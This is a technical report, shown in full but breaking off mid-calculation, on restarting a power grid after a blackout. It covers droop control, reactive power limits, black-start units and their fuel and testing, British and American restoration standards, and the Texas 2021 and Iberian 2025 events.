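# Restarting a power grid after a blackout without central or AI control

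## Why a dead grid cannot simply be switched back on

An electricity grid connects power stations to customers through lines, transformers and switches. Normally nearly all of the grid is live, so a power station that has stopped can restart using electricity from stations that are still running. A total blackout removes that supply. Operators then carry out a black start, in which they start one power station without outside electricity, use its output to energise lines and start other stations, and reconnect customers as generation grows.

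The practice dates from the blackout of 9 November 1965. Automatic controls shut off a line between New York State and Ontario, and within 20 minutes about 30 million customers had lost power, some for up to 13 hours. According to *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), the main difficulty for many utilities was restarting stations without outside power. The federal inquiry concluded that many utilities had given little thought to the possibility of having to do this.

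Both the blackout and the recovery leave a grid in separate parts. An island is a live part of a grid that is disconnected from the rest and runs at its own frequency. Islanding is the separation that creates it, whether planned or not. A microgrid is a local grid with clear boundaries, such as one serving a campus or a village, that can run connected to the main grid or alone as an island. Most islands in a restoration are cruder and consist of a stretch of high-voltage line, a generator or two, and whatever customers the operators have connected to keep the generators steady.

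### Frequency and the balance of supply and demand

Grids carry alternating current. The voltage swings from positive to negative and back 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and most of the world, and 60 times in North America. In a conventional power station, a spinning magnet produces that swing, so the frequency depends on how fast the magnet turns. All such generators on a connected grid turn in step. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that sets North American reliability standards, likens the whole grid to one large machine.

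The wires store almost no energy. When customers draw more power than the turbines deliver, the difference comes from the motion of the spinning machines, so they slow down and frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, the machines speed up and frequency rises. NERC compares frequency to the water level in a tank that pumps fill and customers drain. Anyone with a meter can read the frequency anywhere in an island, without a message from anyone else.

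How fast the level moves is a matter of arithmetic. For a single machine,

2H × d(f/f₀)/dt = Pₘ − Pₑ

where f is the frequency, f₀ its normal value, Pₘ the mechanical power coming in from the turbine and Pₑ the electrical power going out, both as fractions of the machine's rating. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy of the spinning mass could supply the machine's full output. Take H as 4 seconds and a shortfall of 10%. Frequency then starts to fall at about 0.6 Hz per second on a 50 Hz system. A 50 MW generator alone on an island meets that shortfall when operators connect 5 MW of customers, a few thousand homes. On a 30,000 MW grid with the same inertia constant, the same 5 MW would move frequency by about a thousandth of a hertz per second.

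Operators cannot close all the switches at once, mainly because the first generator would have to supply a whole region. Its frequency would collapse, and protection relays (devices that open a circuit breaker when a measurement leaves its safe range) would disconnect it to prevent damage. Too little demand is also a problem because many generators cannot run steadily below a minimum output. Operators therefore add customers in demand blocks, which are groups reconnected in one switching step, and wait after each block for the generators to raise their output to match.

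### Droop: sharing load without communication

The device that does the catching up is the governor, which measures a generator's speed and admits more steam, water or fuel when the speed drops. NERC compares it to the cruise control of a car. Most governors follow a rule called droop:

R = −(Δf / f₀) / (ΔP / P_rated)

Here Δf is the change in frequency, ΔP is the change in the generator's output and P_rated is its full output. The droop, R, is usually 5%, which on a 50 Hz system means that frequency falls 2.5 Hz between no load and full load.

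A governor that always returns frequency to exactly 50 Hz works better than droop, which lets frequency sag, for a generator running alone, but it fails when two or more run together. *AGC (Chapter 9 of W&W)*, a set of Iowa State University course notes on generation control, explains that no two machines have exactly the same reference speed. When one corrects the frequency, the other registers an error and corrects it back, and this continues indefinitely. Droop prevents this conflict by giving each machine a definite output for each frequency.

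It also divides the work fairly. Suppose a 100 MW generator and a 20 MW generator, both with 5% droop, supply an island, and operators add 12 MW of customers. Frequency settles 0.25 Hz lower. The larger machine has picked up 10 MW and the smaller one 2 MW, in proportion to their size, and neither has received an instruction. (The real drop would be slightly smaller, because motors slow down with the frequency and draw less power.)

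Droop cannot return the frequency to normal. The frequency stays 0.25 Hz low until a person or a control system raises a generator's set point, the output it produces at normal frequency. A central computer does this every few seconds on a large grid, but on a small island a person at the machine can do it by hand.

### Voltage and reactive power

Frequency settles at the same value everywhere in an island, while voltage varies from place to place. Operators control voltage largely through reactive power, the part of the electricity that maintains the electric and magnetic fields in alternating-current equipment. Motors and transformers absorb reactive power. It does no useful work for customers, but voltage falls when there is too little of it and rises when there is too much.

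During a restoration, the usual danger is excess voltage. A long high-voltage line with no customers on it behaves like a capacitor and produces reactive power, so energising it raises the voltage, sometimes far enough to damage equipment or trip the line out again. Kirby and Hirst note in *Maintaining System Blackstart in Competitive Bulk-Power Markets*, a study from the late 1990s, that generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing the surplus reactive power, but are less stable when absorbing it than when producing it. The operator has to know how much reactive power each line will produce and whether the generators running at the time can absorb it.

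High voltage can also cause a blackout. An expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, traced the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids on 28 April 2025 to over-voltage, according to PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout*.

### The power a power station needs

A power station is itself a customer. Before a coal-fired station can produce anything, it must run conveyors, pulverisers, fans, cooling pumps and control systems. Most generators also need a current to create the magnetic field inside them. This demand is station service, and it varies enormously with the type of plant. Gracia and colleagues give these typical figures for a cold start:

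| Type of station | Start-up power, % of full output | For a 500 MW station |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 7 to 8 | 35 to 40 MW |
| Coal and other steam plant | 7 to 8 | 35 to 40 MW |
| Gas turbine | 1.5 to 2 | 7.5 to 10 MW |
| Hydroelectric | 0.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 5 MW |

A diesel generator can cover the needs of a hydroelectric station. Keeping 40 MW of spare generation beside every steam plant would be very expensive, so steam plants mostly get their starting power over a cranking path, the route of lines and transformers from a station that can start itself. A restart therefore proceeds from small power sources to larger ones. A battery starts a diesel engine, the diesel supplies a water or gas turbine, and the turbine energises a line to a larger station. That station draws power for some time before it delivers any. Delay makes restarting harder, because conditions inside a station deteriorate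 while its auxiliary equipment stands idle.

Other parts of the system also depend on electricity. Gas-fired plants rely on pipeline pressure, and many pipeline compressors are electric. Transmission circuit breakers work from stored energy when the grid is dead, and Kirby and Hirst write that they must usually be able to open, close and open again without outside power. A large battery needs a separate power supply for its controls, communications and cooling before it can energise anything, according to pv Europe.

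### Two kinds of inverter, and why rooftop solar stops

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current. An inverter, a set of fast electronic switches, converts it to alternating current, and the inverter's programming determines whether it is useful in a blackout.

A grid-following inverter measures the voltage already on the wires, synchronises with it and feeds in current to match. Without that voltage, it has nothing to synchronise with, so it stops. A grid-forming inverter sets voltage and frequency itself, as a spinning generator does, and can energise a dead network. Several grid-forming inverters can share load by the same droop rule that generators follow, implemented in software.

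Most inverters in service are grid-following and cannot form a grid of their own. Spain had 2,400 MW of residential solar by the end of 2023, yet most of its owners lost power in the April 2025 blackout. Energy Connects' *Why Spain's Rooftop Solar Owners Weren't Spared From the Blackout* explains that most European installations, even those with batteries, lack the equipment to run without the grid. The inverter shuts the system off when the grid fails, partly to protect repair crews from live wires they expect to be dead. To have power in a blackout, a household needs a switch that disconnects it from the grid and an inverter that can form its own.

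The semiconductor switches in grid-forming inverters tolerate only about 1.1 to 1.5 times their rated current, according to the IEEE overview *Grid forming*. An electric motor draws about ten times its normal current for the first few seconds. Starting a 1 MW motor directly could therefore require an inverter rated at nearly 7 MW, unless engineers soften the start, for instance by raising the voltage gradually from zero. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grid-Forming Inverters*, updated in March 2026, accordingly treats black start as a design-stage decision that often requires a larger installation.

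In 2019 Gracia and colleagues wrote that nobody used batteries, wind or solar for black start, but in 2020 the 69 MW Dersalloch wind farm restarted part of the Scottish grid. Idaho National Laboratory now considers grid-forming batteries a commercial product, and describes how a 1 MW unit for two Alaskan villages demonstrated a black start in testing. It also reports that the contiguous United States has no large grid deployment yet, and that engineers have little experience with many grid-forming inverters operating together.

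### The order of a restoration

Restoration plans differ in detail but follow a common order. Operators first find out what has failed and how far the blackout extends. They disconnect customers and divide the dead network into sections to prevent accidental re-energising. They then start the stations capable of black start, energise lines from those to other stations, and reconnect customers a block at a time, at first only to give the generators a steady load. Several powered sections, called islands, usually grow at once. When two neighbouring islands are stable, operators synchronise them by matching their voltage, frequency and phase, then close the breaker between them. The remaining customers are reconnected afterwards. Building outward from self-starting sources inside the dead area is called bottom-up restoration. If a neighbouring grid is still live, operators can also bring in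 power from there, which is called top-down restoration. *Black Start*, from the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) in the United States, adds microgrids to the possible starting points for bottom-up restoration. The whole process takes hours to days. In the early stages, operators reconnect customers where their demand helps the generators, with exceptions for safety such as supply to nuclear stations.

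### Four layers of control

Different people and devices carry out these steps, and they depend on different things.

The lowest layer consists of devices that act on local measurements, such as governors, protection relays, grid-forming inverters, and the relays that cut off blocks of customers when frequency drops too low. They respond within seconds and need no message from outside. Many are small computers, but they apply fixed rules that an engineer set in advance. NERC stresses that black-start generators must be able to control frequency in this way.

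People at the site come next. They read the meters on the local panel, work breakers by hand, adjust set points and judge whether equipment is fit to energise.

The control room is the next level up. Its staff monitor the network through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects measurements from distant sites, typically every two to six seconds, and lets operators work switches there. The control room also runs automatic generation control, a program that returns frequency to normal after the governors have stabilized it. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) distinguishes the immediate response of local devices from the later correction, which a central system makes by manual or automated dispatch. Automatic generation control is decades old and works from a formula, so it is automated but not AI.

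The top layer is software or AI that advises or acts. It ranges from a program that checks the safety of the next switching step to AI coordination, in which an AI system chooses, orders or carries out steps across several sites.

"Without central control" can refer to the loss of quite different parts of this structure:

| Meaning | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA has failed | Remote readings and remote switching | Local devices, site staff, and a control room that directs them by telephone or radio |
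| The control room is out of action | Any single view of the network, and orders based on it | Local devices, and site staff with a written plan |
| Decentralised control, in microgrid engineering | Signals between generating units | Each unit's own controller, using its own measurements |
| No AI is available | AI advice and AI action | Everything else, including SCADA and ordinary automation |

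Strictly, losing central control means losing the control room and any software that relies on its data or sends commands through it. Losing AI is a separate event, because a control room can run without AI, and an AI system inside one microgrid could keep working after the control room is lost.

Utilities already plan for the loss of SCADA alone. In the routine Gracia and colleagues describe, staff travel to the important substations, read the gauges aloud to the control centre and operate breakers on its orders. This is slow and depends on voice links that work without grid power.

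Losing the control room is much more serious. Kirby and Hirst, who interviewed experts from 25 utilities, divide a restoration into nine steps. The system operator, the organisation that runs the control room, carries out seven of them, and none of the nine involves AI. Droop will hold an island steady with nobody in charge of the wider network, but it cannot determine which line to energise next or whether the island beyond an open breaker is ready to join.

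## Choosing, fuelling and testing the generators that start first

Few power stations can begin a bottom-up restoration. According to Gracia and colleagues, planners look for low station service, a fast start, fuel on site, enough output to energise lines and start other plants, tolerance of frequency swings, and a short route to the next stations to be started.

Most large stations are poorly suited to starting first. A coal plant's boiler takes many hours to reach working temperature. Combined-cycle plants, which use a gas turbine's exhaust heat to make steam for a second turbine, need several hours to start. Nuclear units usually need several days of inspections and tests, and American safety rules forbid restarting them while the grid is unstable. A nuclear station has backup generators, but its operators must keep the generators' fuel for shutting the reactor down safely.

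A steam plant can sometimes avoid a restart by disconnecting as the grid collapses and continuing to run at low output, supplying only its own pumps and fans. It can then energise a line as soon as operators want it to. The American definition of black-start capability includes such plants. However, the manoeuvre has to work within seconds, and a plant that fails at it must go through a full cold start.

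### The sources that can start themselves

Five types of source can realistically go first. Individual plants vary widely, so the figures below are only rough guides.

| Source | Usual size | Time to first output | How long it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroelectric station | Ten to several hundred MW | A few minutes | Days or longer, while the reservoir lasts |
| Gas turbine with diesel starter | 20 to 200 MW | 10 to 30 minutes | As long as its fuel lasts |
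| Grid-forming battery | One to several hundred MW | Seconds to minutes | Usually one to four hours at full output |
| Grid-forming wind farm | Tens to hundreds of MW | Minutes to about an hour | While the wind blows |
| High-voltage direct-current link | Hundreds of MW to over 1,000 MW | Minutes | While the far end stays live |

At a hydroelectric station, a battery or small diesel generator powers the controls and the oil pumps that open the water gates. Water then turns the turbine, and a battery supplies the current that magnetises the generator. The station has no fuel to prepare and needs little cooling. Many dams already have a diesel generator for their spillway gates, which can also power the controls and pumps. Hydroelectric machines make up about 40% of the units that American owners maintain and test for black start, but only about 10% of the country's generating capacity.

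Hydroelectric power is vulnerable to drought. Its output also dips briefly before rising when the gates open, because the water in the pipe has to speed up, and this limits the size of the first demand blocks. Pumped storage stations pump water uphill and release it later to generate. Gracia and colleagues point out that ordinary trading can empty the upper reservoir, so the owner has to hold some water back for a black start.

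A gas turbine cannot burn fuel until its compressor is turning. A battery starts a diesel engine, which turns the shaft directly or powers a starting motor. The burners then ignite, and the turbine accelerates under its own power. The start fails if the diesel engine does not run or the turbine's fuel pressure is too low. Some turbines can burn either gas or oil, so they can run without the gas pipeline if the changeover works. A gas turbine can change output quickly, but it has less inertia than a large steam turbine, so grid frequency changes faster when operators reconnect customers.

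A grid-forming battery has no shaft to turn, so it needs only a small auxiliary supply to power its controls and cooling. The inverter can then raise the voltage gradually from zero, so that transformers magnetise without a surge of current. In May 2017 the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in southern California, used a battery of about 30 MW and 20 MWh to start a 44 MW gas-fired unit without grid power. At full output the battery would have lasted about 40 minutes, long enough to start a turbine but not to supply a town overnight. As with pumped storage, an owner who trades electricity may have sold the stored energy just before the blackout.

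Wind turbines need a little power to turn into the wind and set the angle of their blades before they can generate. The Dersalloch wind farm in Scotland, which restarted part of the local grid in 2020, has 23 turbines of 3 MW each. In a six-week trial the year before, engineers ran them in grid-forming mode and programmed them to imitate inertia constants from 0.2 to 8 seconds. These trials showed that a wind farm can restart part of a grid when there is wind, but nobody can promise wind on the day of a blackout, as Gracia and colleagues pointed out in 2019. A wind farm is therefore a useful addition to a restoration plan, but a weak choice as a region's only starting point.

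A high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) link carries power between two grids, with a converter at each end. Older converters need a live alternating voltage on both sides, but newer ones can create the voltage on the dead side, as a very large grid-forming inverter would. Strictly, this is top-down restoration, and it fails if the neighbouring grid is also dark. To restart a dead grid, the converter must also be set to hold voltage and frequency while letting its power vary. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that during the Iberian collapse of April 2025, the HVDC line between Spain and France was set to carry constant power and kept doing so until it disconnected, three seconds after the ordinary lines.

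### Reactive power sets a limit too

A unit with plenty of megawatts may still be unable to absorb the reactive power of a long, empty line. Engineers describe a generator's range by its power factor, pf, the ratio of real power to the combined total. The reactive power Q that goes with a real output P is

Q = P × tan(arccos pf)

British rules typically require a conventional generator to be able to run at full output at any power factor between 0.85 when producing reactive power and 0.95 when absorbing it. A 100 MW machine must therefore be able to produce up to 62 MVAr (megavolt-amperes reactive) of reactive power and absorb up to 33 MVAr. An overhead line at 400,000 volts produces roughly 0.6 MVAr per kilometre, so this machine could absorb enough to hold down the voltage on about 55 km of line. Underground cables produce many times more per kilometre.

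An inverter's limit is its total current. If its rating is S, the reactive power available in either direction is at most

Q = √(S² − P²)

A 100 MVA inverter delivering 60 MW has up to 80 MVAr of reactive capacity left. When it delivers very little real power, which is when excess voltage is most likely, almost its whole rating is available for reactive power. A battery can therefore energise more unloaded line than a conventional machine of the same size, although it runs out of energy sooner.

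### Where to put them, and how many

Every transformer and switch between the first unit and the next station can fail, so planners prefer a unit close to the stations it has to start. They also spread units out. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's grid, buys black-start services by region. A government standard gives it until 31 December 2026 to be able to restore 60% of demand within 24 hours in each of seven regions, and all demand within five days.

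NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, a consultation draft from January 2026, assumes that operators can carry out 12 local restoration plans at once, ten in England and Wales and two in Scotland. Each plan starts from a generator that can energise part of the transmission grid within two hours of an instruction. Plans that start from generators on local distribution networks allow eight hours, according to NESO's *Secondary Generator Restoration Guidance*.

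NESO also assumes that the first demand block will have power two and a half hours after it declares a blackout. That time covers finding out what has failed, agreeing a strategy and preparing the network. A unit that starts in five minutes therefore has little advantage over one that takes thirty, and starting reliably matters much more than starting quickly.

NESO's model gives each generating set a 2% chance of failure. If failures were independent, two units would both fail once in 2,500 attempts and three would all fail once in 125,000. But some causes stop every unit together. If c is the chance of such a shared cause, p the chance that a unit fails for reasons of its own, and n the number of units, then

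P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Suppose that each unit has a 2% chance of failing on its own (p), and that there is a 5% chance that a shortage of the fuel they all burn stops every unit (c). Two units then both fail 5.04% of the time, and ten units all fail 5.00% of the time, so the eight extra units lower the risk by only 0.04 percentage points. A second unit that burns a different fuel would reduce c.

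The 2% figure may also be too low for a real blackout. In South Australia in 2016 and Spain in 2025, operators had trouble with units meant to restart the grid. NESO took its modelling assumptions from an industry working group that no longer meets. NESO rates the risk that these assumptions will become outdated at four out of five for both likelihood and impact, the highest combined score among the risks it lists.

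### Texas, February 2021

Texas nearly needed its black-start units when some of them could not run. Early on 15 February 2021, severe cold had disabled so many power stations that the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays could have begun disconnecting more generators, so ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, estimated that the grid had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. Its operators stopped the decline by ordering utilities to cut off customers.

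*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and NERC, reports that generation outages averaged 34,000 MW, nearly half of ERCOT's record winter demand, for more than two consecutive days. American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures* reports that ordered power cuts in Texas came to 20,000 MW and that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

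Daily Energy Insider's *FERC study looks at resources needed to recover from blackouts* reports that the same federal inquiry found the storm had left some black-start units unavailable. A failure rate measured on mild days would not have predicted this, because the cold threatened both the grid and the units meant to restart it.

Fuel was the most important link between them. Texas has little hydroelectric capacity and relies heavily on gas. During the storm, some of the ordered power cuts hit gas wells and processing plants, which further reduced the gas supply to power stations. In a total blackout, every gas-fired unit that depends on an electrically driven pipeline could face the same shortage. A second turbine on the same pipeline would protect against a broken starter motor but not against a loss of gas.

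Regulators had already identified part of the problem. A federal study in 2018 concluded that grid operators had enough black-start units but advised them to address units that could burn only one fuel, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*.

After the storm, FERC and NERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) examined the self-starting units and the "next-start" units that receive power from them first, including how both are fuelled. According to Texas RE, the regional reliability body, the study covered unit testing, fuel switching, delivery infrastructure, supply contracts and coordination between the gas and electricity industries. Companies volunteered to take part, which may have favoured the better prepared. The main conclusion, according to FERC's summary, was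 that the two industries need to plan a restart together.

The investigators recommended a joint recovery plan that examines each unit's fuel diversity, supply arrangements and single points of failure. They also wanted the plan to prioritize the gas facilities that supply the first units, Utility Dive reports. Certain compressors and processing plants would then get electricity early, before most customers, because the next power stations cannot run without them.

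Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022 led to a similar inquiry for the rest of the country. Peters (2025), in *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections recommendations*, traces the inquiry to a request to study whether black-start units would be ready in extreme cold. NERC then published *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* in November 2025 and reprinted the Texas recommendations in an appendix.

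Storing fuel on site removes the dependence on the pipeline, but the quantities are large. A 50 MW turbine running for 72 hours produces 3,600 MWh. At 35% efficiency, it burns about a million litres of diesel, or roughly thirty road tankers' worth. A smaller store can be enough if the unit only has to run until a station with its own fuel takes over, so the planner has to decide how long the first unit may have to run alone before sizing the tank.

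Generators that use different fuels can still fail from the same cause. A hydroelectric station and a gas turbine may depend on the same substation or telephone network, or on control software from the same supplier. Planners should check each pair of units for any single event that would stop both.

### What a test has to prove

The simplest test is to disconnect a station's outside supply and start one unit. This checks the batteries, starter, fuel system and crew. Operators need separate tests to see how the unit behaves when it connects to a dead line or a block of customers.

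| Test | What it checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Start the unit alone | Starter, fuel, auxiliary power, controls | Behaviour on a dead network |
| Energise a dead transformer and line | Surge current, reactive power, protection settings | Frequency control as demand changes |
| Supply demand in steps and hold it | Governor, voltage control, fuel delivery | Whether the next station will start |
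| Start or synchronise another station | Cranking path, switching, communications | Restoration of a whole region |

The test with demand can expose a fault that stays hidden while the unit runs on the main grid. Many stations have both a governor and a controller that holds output at a chosen number of megawatts. On a small island, the two can work against each other and trip the unit. NESO now asks generators for their governor settings for this reason, but the settings are weaker evidence than a stable run on an island.

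The North American standard, NERC's EOP-005, requires less than this. It requires a test of each black-start unit at least once every three calendar years. The unit must start in isolation from the grid and energise a bus, the set of conductors that joins a station's circuits. If the station cannot energise a bus during the test, its owner may instead show that the controls would let the breaker close onto a dead bus. A unit can therefore pass without energising a transmission line or supplying any customers. The transmission operator must also verify its whole restoration plan every five years, but may do so by simulation.

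Some American utilities have run wider tests, and the 2018 federal study found that these tests led them to correct both their restoration plans and the computer models behind them. An operator that relies on simulation depends on such models being accurate.

After the Iberian blackout, ENTSO-E's expert panel called in March 2026 for mandatory tests of black-start generators at least every three years. A 2017 European Union regulation already required this interval. The panel also wants more realistic tests that include island operation, different generator modes and specific kinds of demand, such as hydroelectric pumps or batteries, according to Power Magazine. Pumps and batteries are convenient because engineers can vary their demand without cutting power to a town.

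Digital Substation adds that the panel wants a new test after any significant change to a unit's voltage regulator or protection system. A unit that passed two years ago may behave differently after such a change. The panel's recommendations are voluntary unless regulators turn them into rules.

In Britain, NESO had completed 13 capability assessments by its January 2026 draft and had scheduled four more. The assessments varied considerably in depth. Two were of generators that cannot start themselves but are contracted to join an island once it is live. One tested synchronisation with the wider network, and another involved energising a large transformer between the 275,000-volt and 132,000-volt networks.

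The most thorough test started from the generator and energised busbars at three voltages (132,000, 33,000 and 11,000 volts), a circuit at each of the two higher voltages, and two transformers. The assessments also covered restoring supplies and synchronising other generators. Such a test is much better evidence than an isolated start, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the fleet. It also requires network owners to take live equipment out of service, and NESO lists access to that equipment as a possible cause of delay.

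### Britain's 72-hour requirement

The units that start first are useful only if other stations are able to start after them. Most of these other stations have no restoration contract and cannot start on their own. British rules do not require them to, but do require each station to shut down safely, stay safe for up to 72 hours without outside power, and then be able to restart within the times it has declared.

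Those times have to be realistic for a plant that has been without power for a while. Each generator tells NESO how long it would need to synchronise if power returned after 12, 24, 36, 48 or 72 hours. It also states how large a step in output it can manage while frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz. NESO needs this information to decide which stations to connect and how many customers to add with each.

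The place from which staff control the plant must also keep its voice link to NESO for 72 hours, and public mobile phones do not count as the main link. If staff control the plant remotely, their connection to it must last as long. NESO warns generators not to rely on daily diesel deliveries. It also warns them not to rely on sending people to the site after the blackout, because roads and other services may have failed. For an unstaffed wind farm or battery, the remote link may be the only way to know whether the plant is fit to restart.

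When the 2025 returns closed, generators with 60 GW of the 72 GW of capacity (83%) had confirmed that they would meet the 72-hour requirement by 31 December 2026. Those with 56 GW (78%) had confirmed that they would also complete all the related checks, which cover voice links, control systems, cyber-security and procedures. NESO considers this enough to meet the national restoration target.

The percentages record what owners said they would achieve, so 83% of capacity has not necessarily undergone a three-day test. They exclude offshore generation because the rule does not apply to it retrospectively. NESO's *Assurance Framework for 2025/26* reports that fewer generators than expected submitted their data in the previous round. NESO plans selective on-site checks in the coming years, which would make the declarations more reliable.

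During a restoration in Britain, even a station that meets all these conditions must wait for the national control room's instruction before it synchronises with the grid. Scotland has a partial alternative, since the transmission owners there can deal with generators directly if they lose contact with the control room.

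## Energising lines, adding demand and joining islands

A station waiting for permission to synchronise needs a live network to reach it first. Operators build that network by switching, in the order already outlined. The later steps overlap because each new station needs customer demand to run steadily, and supplying each new block of customers requires more generation.

### Finding out what is safe to use

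In a blackout, some lines are dead because a relay detected a fault on them, and others only because the stations feeding them stopped. Operators have to tell these apart because closing a breaker onto a fallen conductor would probably collapse a small island. They compare SCADA alarms with the records stored in the relays, and send crews where the evidence is missing or contradictory.

They also need to know which power stations can restart. In Britain, NESO may ask each station about the condition of its equipment, any resets or inspections it needs, and whether its answer is based on current or old readings. NESO asks stations not to call the control room unless they must, because calls would tie up telephone lines and staff. Once a station has outside power, control room staff ask which units can run, how soon, at what minimum output, and whether droop control is working.

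Operators next decide which breakers to open. They can open every breaker in the dead area, so that each later closing connects one known piece of equipment. This takes many operations and uses up the breakers' stored energy. If SCADA has failed, somebody must also drive to every substation. Alternatively, operators can open only the breakers that separate the planned route from everything else. This is quicker, but one breaker in an unexpected position could connect a town or a long cable to a generator that cannot support it.

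Protection also works less well on a small island. Many relays recognise a short circuit by the large current that flows into it, and one generator supplies far less current than a whole grid. NESO's *GC0186* (2026), a consultation on changes to the British grid's technical rules, describes how this affects restoration tests. National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, explained that a lone restoration unit might not supply enough fault current to operate the existing busbar protection. Engineers may then need to change settings or install temporary relays. Some members of the working group asked whether other protection methods would be enough. Engineers won't have weeks to settle this during a real restart, so utilities need to prepare the island settings in advance.

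### Energising the cranking path

Once the first unit is running, its operators connect it to a transformer, then a line, then the transformer at the next station. An unloaded line produces reactive power according to its capacitance C and the square of its voltage V:

Q = 2πf × C × V²

The figures below are typical for 50 Hz. The last column shows the length whose reactive output a 100 MW machine could absorb with a limit of 33 MVAr, the British minimum worked out earlier.

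| Circuit | Reactive power per km | Length for 33 MVAr |
|---|---|---|
| 132,000-volt overhead line | 0.05 MVAr | 660 km |
| 275,000-volt overhead line | 0.27 MVAr | 120 km |
| 400,000-volt overhead line | 0.6 MVAr | 55 km |
| 400,000-volt underground cable | 10 MVAr | 3 km |

Planners therefore prefer a lower-voltage route where one exists, and avoid cable. Operators can also run the path below its normal voltage. At 90% of normal voltage, a line produces only 81% as much reactive power.

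The voltage jumps when the breaker closes, before the generator's regulator can react. The jump is roughly

ΔV / V ≈ Q / S_sc

where S_sc is the short-circuit level, a measure of how firmly the generators hold the voltage at that point. A 100 MVA generator behind its transformer might provide about 330 MVA. Connecting 50 km of 400,000-volt line, which produces 30 MVAr, would raise the voltage by about 9%. At a substation on a healthy grid with a short-circuit level of 10,000 MVA, the same line would raise it by 0.3%.

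The voltage also rises along the line, adding to the jump at the start. At 50 Hz, the voltage at the open end is about 1/cos(0.06° × length in km) times the voltage at the sending end. The increase is 2% at 200 km and nearly 10% at 400 km.

With a long enough line, the operator can lose control of the voltage altogether. A generator's voltage normally depends on the direct current in its rotor, which the regulator adjusts. The charging current of an empty line also magnetises the machine, and enough of it will drive the voltage up even when the rotor current is zero. This is self-excitation. If we ignore the reactance of the transformer and line, it can begin when

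Q_line > S / X_d

Here S is the generator's rating and X_d is its synchronous reactance, expressed relative to that rating. A 100 MVA steam or gas turbine generator with an X_d of 2 reaches the limit at 50 MVAr, or about 83 km of 400,000-volt line. A hydroelectric generator of the same size with an X_d of 1 could energise twice that length. Operators can stay below the limit by running two generators together, switching in a reactor (a coil that absorbs reactive power), or connecting some customers before they extend the line.

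### Transformers and the inrush current

Transformers bring a surge of current. If a breaker closes at the wrong point of the voltage cycle, the magnetic flux in the core climbs to

Φ_max = 2Φ_normal + Φ_residual

where the residual part is magnetism left over from when the transformer last lost power. The core saturates at a level not far above its normal peak. Beyond that point the winding offers little resistance to the current, which may reach five to ten times the transformer's rated value and take seconds to die away.

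This inrush current pulls down the voltage of a small island and can trip relays that mistake it for a fault. It also contains strong components at two and three times the grid frequency. A line's capacitance and a generator's inductance resonate at a multiple h of the grid frequency, where

h ≈ √(S_sc / Q)

For the generator and line above, h is about 3.3, close to the third harmonic. The distorted inrush current could then produce an overvoltage that lasts long enough to damage equipment. On the 10,000 MVA grid, h would be about 18, where the inrush current has very little energy.

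The best remedy is to connect the generator, transformer and line while all are dead, then raise the voltage slowly from zero. This avoids most of the inrush, but operators can do it only before the island has customers. Everything added later is exposed to full voltage at once, so the changes proposed in GC0186 would require anyone testing a restoration unit on a dead line to take measures to limit sudden voltage steps.

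### Restarting the larger stations

Power has now reached the next station, whose own equipment is the first large demand on the island. A 500 MW coal station needs 35 to 40 MW before it generates anything. Its crew starts the pumps and fans one at a time, because each motor draws a surge of current as it starts. A 3 MW pump motor that draws ten times its normal current would lower the voltage of the island described above by roughly 8%.

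After a sudden stop, a steam plant's boiler and turbine are still hot, and the crew may be able to restart them quickly. But the turbine's shaft and casing cool at different rates. After a while, the gap between steam and metal temperatures becomes too large, or the shaft bends slightly, and the crew has to let the machine cool evenly before trying again. How long a hot restart remains possible depends on the plant. Suppose the limit is two hours and the next safe start is ten hours after the blackout. If power arrives after 1 hour 50 minutes, the crew can restart the unit, but a further delay of twenty minutes would leave it idle for nearly eight more hours.

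Planners therefore rank stations by their deadlines as well as their size. A plant with a two-hour deadline would miss it under Britain's planning assumptions, in which the first block of demand is connected at two and a half hours. British generators declare restart times for a plant that has already gone 12 hours without power, by which point many steam units would need a cold start.

### When a live neighbour is the better source

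Most of the problems so far arise because the first generator is weak. A live neighbouring grid has a much higher short-circuit level and far more inertia, so energising an empty line hardly changes its voltage and connecting a block of customers hardly changes its frequency. Operators restarting from such a grid can use larger blocks and longer lines, and they don't have to synchronise several islands later.

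Top-down restoration is usually preferable when the neighbour is stable and has power to spare, the lines across the border are undamaged, and the customers or stations to restore are fairly near. It is less useful for areas far from the border, which would have to wait while operators energise hundreds of kilometres of line. The neighbour may also limit the power it sends, since a fault in the recovering area could spread. Operators of large grids therefore often work inward from the border and start islands in the interior at the same time, so that a failure in one effort does not stop the other.

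Britain's links to neighbouring grids are all HVDC, so it relies more on its own units. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* describes a change from a top-down strategy to a mix of top-down and bottom-up, but NESO uses these terms differently from this report. Its "bottom-up" restart begins on local distribution networks and works up to the transmission grid. In this report, a restart from a large British power station is also bottom-up, because it needs no live neighbouring grid.

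### One load step

In this example, a 100 MW unit runs alone at 50 Hz, with 5% droop and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. Operators connect a block of customers that draws 10 MW. The unit is rated at 100 MVA and has at least 10 MW to spare, and the customers' demand does not change with frequency or voltage.

The turbine has not yet reacted, so the spinning mass supplies all the extra power. Frequency starts to fall at

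df/dt = −f₀ × ΔP / (2H × S) = −50 × 10 / (2 × 4 × 100) = −0.625 Hz per second

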